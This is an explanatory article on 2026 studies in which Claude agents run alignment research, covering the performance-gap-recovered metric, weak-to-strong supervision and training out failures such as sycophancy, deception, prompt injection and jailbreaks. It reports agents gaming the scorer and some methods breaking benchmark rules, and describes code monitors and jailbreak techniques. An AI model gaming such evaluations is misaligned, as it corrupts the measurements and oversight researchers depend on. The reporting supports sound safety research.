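# How much of the performance gap AI agents recover on safety research tasks

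## What is the performance gap, and what does recovering it mean?

In automated alignment research, AI agents study how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. The agents are language models with tools. They propose a training method, write and run the code, read a score and try again. The two main experiments so far, from April and August 2026, both come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and its Fellows program. In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a team of Claude agents had reached a "performance gap recovered" (PGR) of 0.97 on a problem where two human researchers had reached 0.23.

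The gap is the difference between the test scores of a small language model and a larger one. AI agents and human researchers both tried to close it, and the study compares them by how much of it each closed. So 0.97 means that the agents closed 97% of the gap, not that they work at 97% of human level. Their figure is a little over four times the humans' figure, but that ratio does not measure how much better the agents are at research.

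### Weak-to-strong supervision

The agents and the humans were working on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a stronger model with only a weaker model's labels. A label is the answer attached to a training example, such as which of two chat replies is better. Developers now get many such labels from people, which works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where they couldn't. If an assistant produced a million lines of complicated code, no reviewer could reliably check whether it was safe or did what was asked, so people would be weak supervisors of a strong model.

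To study that situation in advance, researchers use a small model as the teacher, in place of the human, and a larger model as the student, in place of the AI that has outgrown its overseers. The researchers have the correct labels but keep them from the student, so they can measure afterwards how much performance the student lost by learning from a weak teacher. On a task that people really could not judge, nobody would have the correct labels needed to compute PGR.

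A student that copied every one of its teacher's labels, including the mistakes, would only match the teacher. The hope is that a large model can do better because it has already acquired the relevant ability in pretraining (its initial training on a very large body of text), so the teacher's labels only have to indicate which ability the task requires.

Whether this happens depends largely on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. Burns and colleagues tested two extremes, using labels of equal accuracy. When they flipped correct labels at random, the errors had no pattern for the student to learn, and the student ended up much more accurate than its labels. When they built the teacher from a subset of the student's own internal features, so that the student could reproduce the errors perfectly, the student hardly improved on the teacher.

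### Computing PGR

PGR is calculated from three scores on the same test: the teacher's score, the strong student model's score after training on the teacher's labels, and the same model's score after training on correct labels instead, which is the ceiling.

PGR = (student score − weak teacher score) / (ceiling − weak teacher score)

A PGR of 0 means that the student did only as well as its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that weak labels worked as well as correct ones. PGR is negative if the student does worse than its teacher. It can also exceed 1, because the ceiling comes from one particular training recipe and a better recipe might beat it. Burns and colleagues found that one of their techniques also improved the models trained on correct labels, so they recomputed the ceiling with the technique included.

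Suppose the teacher gets 60% of test questions right and the ceiling is 80%, so the gap is 20 points. (These round numbers are illustrative, not from the April study.) A PGR of 0.23 then means accuracy rises by 4.6 points, to 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 means it rises by 19.4 points, to 79.4%.

Because the gap is the denominator, a measurement error changes PGR more when the gap is narrow. A one-point error in the student's score changes PGR by 0.05 with the 20-point gap here, but would change it by 0.2 with a five-point gap. Errors in the two reference scores also matter. An error in the ceiling matters most when PGR is close to 1, and an error in the teacher's score matters most when PGR is close to 0. With the 20-point gap, measuring the ceiling one point too low raises a PGR of 0.97 to 1.02 but barely changes a PGR of 0.23. Measuring the teacher one point too high lowers a PGR of 0.23 to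 0.19 but barely changes a PGR of 0.97.

A higher PGR also doesn't imply a better model. In a small image-recognition experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to teach two stronger vision models. The first student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 0.58. The second reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 0.42. The more accurate student has the lower PGR because it had a larger gap to recover, so PGRs from different pairs of models can't be used to rank the models.

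PGR can also be positive when training made the strong model worse, because zero on the scale is the teacher's score, which may be lower than what the strong model could do before training. In the 2023 experiments on chess puzzles, some strong students that learned from a much weaker teacher did worse than the same model without fine-tuning (further training on a specific task). Wen and colleagues guarded against this by including a baseline in which they prompted the strong model without training it.

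### Where the measure came from

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced PGR in December 2023. They paired small teachers with larger students on three kinds of task, using models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. For the first, they converted 22 language datasets, on subjects from ethics to commonsense reasoning, to yes/no questions. The second was chess puzzles, where the model had to produce the best move. The third was reward modeling, where the model predicted which of several chatbot replies a person preferred. Reward modeling is the step in training an assistant that turns human judgments into a training signal.

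With plain fine-tuning on the teacher's labels, students beat their teachers almost everywhere, but by very different margins:

- On the language datasets PGR was above 0.2 even for very weak teachers, and often above 0.5 for the largest students.
- On chess it was close to zero with the smallest teachers and could exceed 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size. For a given teacher, larger students recovered less.
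- On reward modeling it was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2.

Simple changes to the training helped, though none helped in every setting. The most successful was a confidence loss, which trains the student towards a weighted mix of the teacher's label and the student's own yes-or-no prediction. For the largest students, the weight on their own prediction rose to 0.75. This loss lets the student keep its answer when the teacher's label contradicts it. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. On chess, a chain of intermediate models helped, with each teaching the next larger one. On reward modeling, first training the student on the text of the conversations without the preference labels added roughly 0.1 to 0.2 to PGR.

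OpenAI wrote in its public announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), that a GPT-2-level model could elicit most of GPT-4's capabilities. That is a fair description of the results on language datasets with the confidence loss, but a poor one of the reward modeling results. The difference matters for the 2026 results because the April agents also worked on preferences between chat replies, the kind of task on which the original methods did worst. But the models and data were different, so the 2023 figures cannot serve as a baseline for the 2026 ones.

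Burns and colleagues attached two main caveats to their setup, and both suggest that PGR on today's models is too optimistic. The first is that large language models learn from human text, so they may become very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say, including the errors, but their pretraining doesn't teach them to imitate a smaller model. To test the effect of imitation, the team added the smaller teacher model's answer to every question, which made copying trivial. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. The test was deliberately extreme, but it shows that most of the recovered gap depended on copying being hard.

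The other caveat is leakage from pretraining. The strong models' pretraining text contains people doing much the same tasks at a human level, so the ability was probably easy to elicit. For the largest models, a prompt with five correctly answered examples was competitive with fine-tuning on many of the language tasks. Abilities beyond the human level would not appear in the pretraining text and might be harder to elicit. The image experiment was a partial check, because its strong models had seen no classification labels in pretraining and still recovered around half of the gap.

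Students also overfit to their teachers. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first, then fell before the end of the first pass through the training data as it began to learn the teacher's mistakes. The mathematical bounds in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also suggest that the student's error depends on the teacher's quality and that too much training on weak labels increases that error. Much of the experimental work has been limited to yes/no classification. Ye's *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* tried to address this by using tasks closer to practical alignment, and students again outperformed their teachers.

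### Safety headroom closed

The August study uses a different measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude agents train small open models to stop misbehaving in known ways, such as deceiving users or caving to a user's mistaken belief. The model that a method is meant to improve is the target model. There is no weak teacher in this setup, so there is no PGR either. For each safety benchmark (a standard test with a fixed scoring rule) the study reports the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

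headroom closed = (score after training − score before training) / (perfect score − score before training)

On one of the hallucination benchmarks, for instance, the untrained target model scored 0.577 out of 1, which left headroom of 0.423. A method that raised the score to about 0.79 would close half of that gap.

Each failure has three to five such benchmarks, and the agents' overall score is the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed on each, which is the nth root of the product of the n fractions. Closing 0.9, 0.9 and 0 of the gap on three benchmarks gives a score of 0, where an ordinary average would give 0.6. Closing 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gives about 0.43. The overall score is also 0 if any benchmark gets worse. Chen and colleagues chose this mean so that a large gain on one benchmark could not make up for a failure on another.

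The drawback is that when one of the fractions is near zero, a small change in it can move the overall score a lot. Suppose the hallucination benchmark above had 200 questions, about the average in the study, each marked right or wrong. One more correct answer would close a little over 1% of its headroom. If two other benchmarks stood at 0.9, that one answer would raise the overall score from 0 to about 0.21, a jump that shouldn't be given much weight.

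As with PGR, measurement error matters more when the gap is narrow. Chen and colleagues only included benchmarks on which the target model started below 0.9, which leaves at least ten points of headroom. With a ten-point gap, a one-point error still changes the fraction closed by 0.1. They also required a starting score above 0.05, because a score near zero may mean the model lacks an ability that a safety method could not be expected to supply.

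A PGR and a headroom figure cannot be compared, although both run from 0 to 1 and describe a share of a gap. If the strong model in the illustrative example scored 60% before training, the same as its teacher, then its 79.4% accuracy after training gives a PGR of 0.97 against a ceiling of 80%. The same improvement closes 0.49 of the headroom to a perfect score. The PGR ceiling is a score that a copy of the model has reached, whereas a model with two or three billion parameters may be unable to reach a perfect score under any training. A headroom figure well below 0.97 therefore doesn't show that the August agents did worse than the April ones.

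### Tasks with a score, and tests kept apart

These measures all make research outcome-gradable, meaning that success can be measured with a number, without an expert judging the work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the April study for general readers, calls such tasks "crisp", as opposed to "fuzzier" ones. Anthropic writes that it chose weak-to-strong supervision because the problem is unusually well suited to automation, and that most alignment problems are not nearly as neat.

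A numerical score lets agents hill-climb, which means repeatedly changing a method and keeping whatever raises the score. It helps if each attempt is quick. A training run took less than two hours in the April study and about half an hour in the August one, so agents could try many variations.

The more variations agents try against one test, the more likely it is that the best-scoring one suits the peculiarities of that test. The usual protection is a held-out test, which plays no part in developing the method, but how strictly a test is held out varies. In the April study, the test examples were separate from the training examples and the agents never received the labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and got a PGR back each time. As Wen and colleagues acknowledge, this in effect made the test set a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods.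 Chen and colleagues were stricter. For each failure, they used a held-out benchmark that tests the same kind of misbehavior in different material. The agents knew it existed but never saw its name, questions or scores. For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing, the held-out benchmark moves the attack into a setting where the model is using software tools.

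Human researchers need the same protection. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against the correct labels many times during development, so they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets until the end. They also found that stopping a student's training when it scored best on the correct labels, which they called cheating, raised PGR on the language datasets by 0.10 compared with choosing the stopping point using only the weak labels.

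## How did Claude agents reach 0.97 where human researchers reached 0.23?

For the April study, Wen and colleagues chose two small open models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The teacher, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, has half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the student, Qwen3-4B-Base, has four billion. "Base" means that the student had been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation. The team wanted a large gap between the two models and a teacher that did better than guessing, because the student could learn nothing from labels no better than coin flips. Both models also had to be small enough for quick experiments.

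### Three judging tasks

The student made yes-or-no judgments about pairs of chat replies, solutions to math problems, and computer programs. For each task, the team trained the teacher on one set of examples and had it label a second set for the student. They then tested the student on new examples from the same sources (in-distribution) and on examples from different or harder sources (out-of-distribution).

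| Task | What the student judges | Training and in-distribution test | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat preference | Which of two replies is better | HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 |
| Math | Whether a solution is correct | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | Problems from AIME 2024 and 2025 |
| Coding | Whether a program is correct | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

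The HelpSteer datasets contain chat replies that people have rated. RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 test how well a model tells good replies from bad ones. AIME is an American mathematics competition for high-school students. DAPO-Math-17K is a large collection of math problems, and TACO is a large collection of programming problems.

The team tried to remove shortcuts from this data. They made sure a model couldn't solve the tasks just by remembering its pretraining text. In the coding data, they balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, so that a model couldn't use a problem's difficulty to predict the answer.

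These precautions worked best on chat preference. On math and coding, the agents found ways to get the right answers that used neither the teacher's labels nor the student's own abilities. The team therefore let the agents repeatedly improve their scores only on chat preference, and reserved math and coding to test whether the methods transferred. The scores of 0.97 and 0.23 are both for chat preference and combine in-distribution and out-of-distribution test examples.

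### Seven days of human tuning

The human researchers were two of the study's own authors. They spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers:

- **Training on weak labels.** The student learns from all of the teacher's labels, as in the basic version of OpenAI's 2023 experiments.
- **Training on confident weak labels.** The student learns only from examples on which the teacher was sure of its answer, since those labels are more likely to be right.
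- **Unsupervised elicitation.** This method does without the teacher. The student answers the questions itself, with no worked examples to follow, and its own answers supply the training labels.
- **Critic training.** Reinforcement learning (training by reward) teaches the student to write critiques that help the weak teacher judge better.

For the prompting baseline, they used a carefully optimized prompt that Anthropic had already used with its own pretrained models.

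The best human result, 0.23, probably came from the first method on the list. The charts label what seems to be the same point as the strongest human baseline in one place and as an implementation of the 2023 method in another. Most of the baselines scored around 0.2 across the three tasks, so the chat result wasn't unusually low.

The two researchers adjusted the settings of known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. This is one of several differences that affect how fair the comparison is.

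### Five days of automated search

Anthropic ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in parallel, each in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment where it could write and run code. The agents shared a forum for their findings and a store for their code, and the team kept the logs outside the sandboxes so that no agent could delete them by accident. The agents started with code for training and running the models, and with working versions of the human researchers' baselines. So they were building on the human work, and Anthropic counts their five days as additional to the humans' seven.

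The correct labels stayed outside the sandboxes, so an agent had to send the student's test judgments to a remote server to get a PGR. Agents could submit as many times as they wanted, which also gave them many chances to game the scorer.

The team prescribed no procedure, but in a typical cycle, an agent might start from the suggestion to think about how the training data is weighted. It reads the baseline code and the other agents' posts. It then guesses that the teacher's confident labels contain most of the useful signal and that its uncertain ones are mostly noise. If so, the student might learn better by seeing the confident examples first.

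The agent looks for a way to test this guess using little compute before it commits to a full training run. If the guess holds up, the agent writes a program that trains the student for two passes over the confident half of the data, then three gentler passes over all of it. It submits the student's judgments and receives a PGR. If the score is poor, the agent may find the cause in the training logs, fix it and rerun the program. If the score is good, it removes parts of the method one at a time to see which ones matter. It then posts the result to the forum, uploads the code and chooses what to try next. One of the agents' simpler methods trains the student this way, and it scored 0.68.

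The nine agents worked for a total of 800 hours, or about 89 hours each. The total is enough time for 400 back-to-back training runs of the full two hours each. The agents' highest PGR was 0.97. The five methods that Wen and colleagues describe in detail also scored far above the human result, between 0.62 and 0.93. The search cost about $18,000 in model usage and computing, or roughly $22 per agent-hour, not counting the researchers' time building the tasks and the scorer.

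### Different starting directions

The agents that reached 0.97 had some human help, because the team gave each one a different suggestion for where to start. The suggestions were short and deliberately vague. One was to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another was to reweight the training data. In *Import AI 454*, Clark (2026) quotes a third, which was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation.

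The team also ran nine agents without any such directions. These agents improved more slowly and ended at almost three times the human score, or somewhat below 0.69. So the directions account for roughly 0.3 of the 0.74 difference between the human result and the best agent result. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* described the different directions as critical for success. They were critical for reaching 0.97, but the agents didn't need them to beat the humans.

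Why did the undirected agents do worse? The explanation that Wen and colleagues offer is that they all settled on similar ideas. To measure this, the team had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as data filtering, changes to the loss function, or self-training, where the student learns from its own predictions. At each step they calculated the Shannon entropy of the families that the agents were working on:

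H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents working in family i. If all nine agents are in the same family, the entropy is 0 bits. If each is in a different family, it is log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. If six agents are trying self-training and three are filtering data, it is about 0.9 bits.

Without directions, the agents soon concentrated on a few families, especially self-training, and entropy fell quickly, which the researchers call entropy collapse. With directions, the agents stayed spread out. Entropy is a fairly coarse measure here, because two very different ideas in the same family count as one approach. Its maximum also falls as agents finish, to 2.3 bits when five are left, so some of the decline late in a run may only reflect the smaller number of agents. The team left out points with fewer than five agents.

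Entropy collapse is a plausible reason for the lower score, but the evidence comes from only one team of each kind, and automated research runs can differ a lot by chance. In *Fork-and-Flush* (2026), eight runs with the same model and starting point on a single task had best scores ranging from 68.3 to 100, and much more computing time did not close the gaps. Nine agents who read each other's findings also can't be counted as nine independent runs, because one early discovery can change what all of them do next. The difference between the two April teams is large, but nobody knows how much of it would remain if the experiment were repeated.

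There is some support from a different task. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, had agents improve the training recipe for a small language model under strict limits on file size and training time. The score was the number of bits the model needed to encode each byte of text, so lower was better. Each arrangement of agents got 200 trials:

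| Arrangement | Reduction in bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Ten agents with different specialties | 0.73% |
| Ten identical agents | 0.60% |
| One agent working alone | 0.52% |
| Agents without the record of earlier trials | 0.33% |

Dividing up the work gave a small advantage over using identical agents, but access to earlier results seems to have mattered more. These are also single runs, so the order of the first three is uncertain.

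The August study by Chen and colleagues is evidence that directions aren't important, at least for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. Thirty runs that began with a human researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. The agents' ideas became slightly less diverse over time while their scores kept rising, and the breadth of their search did not correlate with how well they did.

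This does not necessarily contradict the April result. The August agents had to implement complete proposals faithfully before trying anything else, whereas the April agents received only a hint. All of the August agents also started with a survey of the relevant literature, which may have served some of the same purpose as the April hints. Opus 4.8 may also be better at choosing where to start. The August comparison includes many more runs, so it is the better guide to whether current agents need human ideas, but it doesn't settle whether vague hints would help them.

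### How much structure to give the agents

Wen and colleagues also drew a general lesson from developing the system, which is that the agents did better with less imposed structure. They warn that they did not validate their development findings at full scale, and they give no scores for them, so they are best read as practical advice from people who had watched many development runs.

The team tried making agents follow a fixed workflow: propose ideas, make a plan, write the code, run a quick test, do the full training, analyze the results and repeat. These agents did worse than agents given no workflow, because different ideas need different treatment. If an idea depends on an untested assumption, it makes sense to check the assumption first, but the fixed workflow led agents to start a full training run before they had done so. Agents without a workflow designed small experiments and trained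 in full only once the idea looked sound.

Agents also did badly when the team gave them a large pool of specific research ideas that Claude had written in advance. They made much less progress than with vague directions. The pool was heavily concentrated on a few approaches such as self-training, much like the ideas of the undirected agents. Further rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced this problem but didn't remove it. Many of the ideas also sounded principled but failed in practice. An agent developing ideas as it went could have dropped them after the first bad results, but an agent with a list spent computing time on them anyway.

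The team makes a similar argument against evolutionary search, in which a program keeps high-scoring ideas, varies them and discards the rest. Such a program maintains variety well but uses only the final score. If a promising method fails because its training becomes unstable, an evolutionary search might abandon the whole approach, whereas an agent can read the training logs, find the cause, change a setting and try again. This is a reasonable argument for using a language model to decide what to try next, but it is less clear how much of it rests on a direct comparison.

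Agents also need a good way to learn what the others have found. The team tried a database with keyword search, a more capable search tool on a remote server, and copying all the findings into every agent's sandbox. Copying worked best. Even with the more capable tool, agents tended to type in keywords, so they found only what they already knew to look for. With the files in their sandboxes, they could browse and come across something unexpected.

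Later work supports the value of sharing. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum from a run on sycophancy (caving to a user's mistaken belief), the share of safety headroom closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Removing the literature review lowered it more, from 29.4% to 20.7%, and removing internet access had no detectable effect. Each condition was again run only once.

The advice against fixed workflows has held up less clearly. Every agent in the August study had to rank several candidate methods, write up its first choice as a short paper and get its code approved before training. The agents still made progress on all ten failures they worked on. They might have done better with a looser procedure, which nobody tested, but a fixed sequence evidently doesn't prevent useful work. The papers also let a person see what each agent was trying to do, a benefit that scores don't measure.

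### What the researchers claimed

Wen and colleagues conclude that automated research on problems with gradable outcomes "is already practical". They expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. They think people will increasingly need to find measures that agents can optimize without merely exploiting quirks of the test.

They also question how much "research taste", a sense of which ideas are likely to work, is needed. Agents can run so many experiments that they may find good methods without it, and several directions that the researchers had expected to fail turned out well. That inference is fair for a task where a training run takes under two hours and returns a number, but if each experiment took weeks, choosing badly would waste far more time.

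Anthropic wrote that the agents' success is "certainly not a sign" that frontier models are general-purpose alignment scientists, and that human oversight remains essential. Agents tried to game the scoring even in this narrow setting, and the team had to detect and disqualify those entries. One of the top methods also produced no statistically significant improvement when tried on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system.

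A more ambitious hope behind the choice of task is that agents will find a weak-to-strong method that works across many domains. Anthropic could then use it to train agents to evaluate aspects of research that have no simple score, such as how well someone has scoped a project. The April study doesn't demonstrate this step, which would need a method that transfers reliably.

People chose the problem, built the tasks, tuned the baselines, wrote the scoring system and caught the cheating. Clark went further than the researchers and called proposing directions the only meaningful human role, which gives people too little credit. The starting directions were probably the easiest human contribution to do without, given how well the undirected agents did.

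### Has anyone repeated it?

As of early October 2026, no one appears to have published an independent rerun of the April experiment. The August study used a different task and shares two authors with the April study, so it doesn't count as one.

Other researchers can attempt a rerun, because the team released its code, datasets and baselines. According to SourcePulse's *automated-w2s-research*, a summary of the code release, the license permits commercial use. The summary also says that in the simplest way of running the software on one's own computer, the agent may be able to reach the correct labels, which would make its score meaningless. A valid rerun would therefore need isolated environments. Repeating both the directed and undirected searches several times would also show how much the results vary by chance. At the April price, each additional search with nine agents would cost about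 $18,000.

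## Can agents train known alignment failures out of models?

Weak-to-strong supervision stands in for a problem developers expect to face later. AI agents have also worked on faults that models already have, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or helping with disguised harmful requests. Many of these faults have public benchmarks, so an agent can train a model and then test whether the training reduced the fault.

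### A3, an agent that repairs one fault at a time

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), published a month before the April study, introduced an agent that starts from a single example of misbehavior and tries to train that behavior out of the model.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly, the user objects, and the model gives in. A3 first writes a hypothesis about what triggers this fault, which defines a category of similar conversations. Each later hypothesis changes at most two things about an earlier one, such as its topic or structure. For every hypothesis, A3 generates 20 conversations that should trigger the fault and 20 benign counterparts, in which the model's first answer was wrong and it should accept the correction. A3 chooses the next hypothesis based on how often the model failed. Ten rounds, with five or six hypotheses each, produce at least 1,000 conversations of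 each kind.

A second agent fine-tunes the model on this data. It mixes in ordinary training examples so that the model keeps its other skills, and it chooses settings such as the learning rate and the weight of each hypothesis. After each training run, it reads the results and adjusts the settings, for 30 rounds. About a tenth of the hypotheses, those least like the rest, are held out for testing.

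The goal was a failure rate under 5% and a loss of no more than 1% on capability benchmarks, with as few false positives as possible. A false positive is a benign conversation in which the model is too defensive. False positives matter because otherwise a model could score perfectly on sycophancy by never accepting a correction.

Zhang and colleagues tried A3 on Qwen-2.5-7B Instruct, a chat model with seven billion parameters. They targeted sycophancy, political bias and nested jailbreaks, which combine several simple tricks for getting a model to answer a harmful request. On sycophancy conversations kept out of training, the repaired model failed 5.3% of the time, narrowly missing the 5% goal, and gave 1.1% false positives. For nested jailbreaks, the team also tried a simpler procedure, which generates ten times as many prompts as needed and trains on the tenth that draw the worst responses.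 The model trained this way had a failure rate of 12.7% on the test conversations.

A3 generated all of these test conversations itself, and its results on other people's benchmarks are weaker. On an established sycophancy benchmark, the rate of sycophantic answers fell from 68% to 42%, which is 38% of the largest possible improvement. On a political neutrality benchmark, the score rose from 45.7% to 70.4%, or 45% of the largest possible improvement. Scores on two benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning barely changed.

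Llama-3.1-8B Instruct was harder to repair than Qwen because it easily lost its general abilities. When the team trained it with settings that had worked for Qwen, its score on a knowledge benchmark fell from 46% to 12%. A3 avoided this by giving 85% of the training budget to ordinary examples, but that left little for the repair, and the sycophancy failure rate fell by only a little over two percentage points.

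In *ReSI*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Shanghai AI Laboratory and several universities later tested A3 on four newer models as a comparison for their own automated method. A3 made all four models more resistant to a standard set of jailbreaks, in one case cutting the attack success rate from 85% to 20%. But the share of harmless requests each model answered fell by 3.6 to 5.6 points. A persistent multi-turn attack that the team had kept out of training still succeeded against the repaired models 57% to 96% of the time. These results come from single runs by a team with a competing method, so the exact figures shouldn't carry much weight.

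### Ten failures and how far they shrank

A3 could only adjust the data and settings of one kind of training. In the August study by Chen and colleagues, agents could use any training method that fit the time limit. They worked on ten failures, each in a small open model. The last two columns below come from a chart in the study's first edition, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026).

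| Failure | What the model does wrong | Target model | Methods tried | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | Under pressure, contradicts what it otherwise gives as true | Gemma-2-2B | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in data or tool output | Qwen3.5-2B | 151 | 79% |
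| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | Phi-4-mini | 152 | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it should not | Phi-4-mini | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source text does not support | Llama-3.2-3B | 200 | 40% |
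| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Olmo-3-7B | 188 | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 221 | 26% |

The deception agents worked on three parts of MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked plainly. For example, a model might name Canberra as the capital of Australia, then name Sydney when the user offers a tip for that answer. The jailbreak benchmarks disguise harmful requests by adding a string of characters that an algorithm has optimized, using a role-play persona, or rewording the request. One of the social bias tests has the model write reference letters and checks whether it describes men and women differently.

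The best methods closed 59% of the headroom on average. The order of the table doesn't show which failures are easiest to fix, because each row has its own benchmarks and most neighboring rows have different target models. For each failure, Chen and colleagues also chose the usable model with the most room to improve, so the results come from small models that misbehaved a lot to begin with.

The sycophancy score is low partly because it is a geometric mean, which one weak result pulls down more than it would an ordinary average. The score is 26%, whereas an ordinary average would have been 36%. The best method closed 67.7% of the headroom on a test of whether the model's feedback flatters the user, and 33.3% on ELEPHANT, a test of social sycophancy. The overall score implies that it closed only about 8% on the third benchmark, which tests whether the model's factual answers shift toward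 what the user believes. Of the three benchmarks, this one is closest to the study's own definition of sycophancy.

These scores are also the best of many attempts, so they partly reflect luck. For deception, though, Anthropic reports an average of 85% across several runs, close to the 82% in the table, so that result does not depend on one lucky run.

### From literature survey to leaderboard

A team of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure. Before they started, four other Claude agents searched the web for earlier work and wrote a shared survey. Each entry gives a method's main idea, the conditions under which it should help, and the settings needed to reproduce it.

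The five agents then received a briefing that defined the failure and named the benchmarks that counted. For each benchmark, it gave the target model's current score and a short hint. For one hallucination benchmark, the hint was to answer using only what the passage states.

An agent begins each attempt by reading the survey and the results so far, searching the web again and ranking a few ideas. Before training, it must write up its first choice as a short paper with a motivation, at least five references, the training objective, the data and the settings. It can't change the paper afterwards, so it can't adjust its reasoning to fit the score.

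One of these papers is about sycophancy. The agent proposes to take questions from a public dataset and have the target model answer them. A template then adds an objection from the user, such as "Are you sure?" followed by a different answer. The target model writes two replies, one when told to stand by its answer and one when told to concede. The agent trains the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the first reply more likely relative to the second. It argues that training on good replies alone would teach the model to imitate them but leave it just as inclined to give in.

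Next, a monitor, another copy of Opus 4.8, checks the code against the rules. A second monitor compares the code with the paper and rejects the method if they differ in any important way or if the paper omits anything needed to repeat the work. Approval applies only to that exact code, so any edit requires another review.

The approved program trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate evaluator then runs the benchmarks and returns the overall score, the fraction of the gap closed on each benchmark, and a pass or fail on general abilities. Agents hand over a trained model and never see the benchmark questions, so they have fewer ways to game the scorer than in the April study, where they submitted answers to test questions.

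The agent posts its result and code to a forum, where the other four agents can build on them. It then starts again in a fresh session, with a file of notes as its only memory of earlier attempts. The agents repeat this until the scores level off, for up to 48 hours. On average, the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of a run. Model usage cost about $4 per agent-hour, so five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the GPUs.

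### What the agents could not use

The rules barred agents from training on benchmark data in any form and from using text from Claude or any model larger than the target.

The second rule matters because Claude already behaves much better than a model with two billion parameters. If an agent could write good answers for the target to copy, the scores would mostly measure how well a small model imitates Claude. That method also wouldn't help align a model more capable than any available teacher. The agents could use only public datasets, templates and the target model's own output, as in the sycophancy example.

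The rule on benchmark data is harder to enforce. The agents know which benchmarks count and can read about them online, so a template can resemble a test without copying any of its questions. The monitor has to judge when resemblance becomes cheating, and a later check found a few methods that broke the rule. The held-out benchmarks give some protection, and the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten.

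### Which parts of the setup mattered

The evidence that the forum and the literature survey helped comes from four sycophancy searches, which Chen and colleagues ran once each. These were the best scores after 150 methods:

| What the agents had | Headroom closed |
|---|---|
| Forum, literature survey and internet | 23.3% |
| Literature survey and internet | 17.1% |
| Forum and literature survey | 29.4% |
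| Forum only | 20.7% |

The experiment gives only weak support for the value of the forum or the survey, because when the team repeated a condition, the results differed by more than the gaps in this table. The agents did best without the internet, by about six points, but that difference is probably chance, since it's hard to see why losing internet access would help. The forum's apparent benefit is about the same size, so it could also be chance.

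### The capability gate

A model may stop misbehaving only because training has damaged its general abilities, such as following instructions. The evaluator therefore put every trained model through a capability gate, which rejects a method if it measurably damages these abilities. The gate has 300 academic knowledge questions from MMLU, 200 grade-school math problems from GSM8K, and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys precise instructions about the form of its answer. A method fails if, on any of the three, the 95% confidence interval for the trained model lies entirely below the interval for the untrained model.

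This test is lenient. If a model scores 65% on a 200-question benchmark, the interval extends about 6.6 points on either side, so two such intervals stop overlapping only when the scores are about 13 points apart. A standard significance test on the difference would need a gap of only about nine points. Comparing the models question by question would usually be more sensitive still, since both answer the same questions. Chen and colleagues estimate that a drop passes their gate unless it exceeds roughly 11 to 13 points, and they write that the gate rules out a collapse but does not certify that abilities are unchanged.

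Scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge, stayed flat or rose for eight of the ten reported methods. Math scores held up for seven, but the method targeting reward hacking, which has the best safety score in the study, lost 10 points on GSM8K.

Instruction-following got worse on all ten failures, with drops of 9.5 to 12 points for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination. All these drops passed the gate, though several would probably fail a standard significance test. A drop on all ten is also unlikely to be noise, even though the comparisons aren't fully independent because they use the same prompts and some share a target model.

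In its paper on the winning deception method, the agent explains one way this can happen. To resist pressure, a model has to ignore manipulative text added to a question. It can easily learn to ignore all added text, including a legitimate request to answer in a certain format. The agent anticipated this and included training examples in which the model obeys such requests, but instruction-following still fell by at least 9.5 points.

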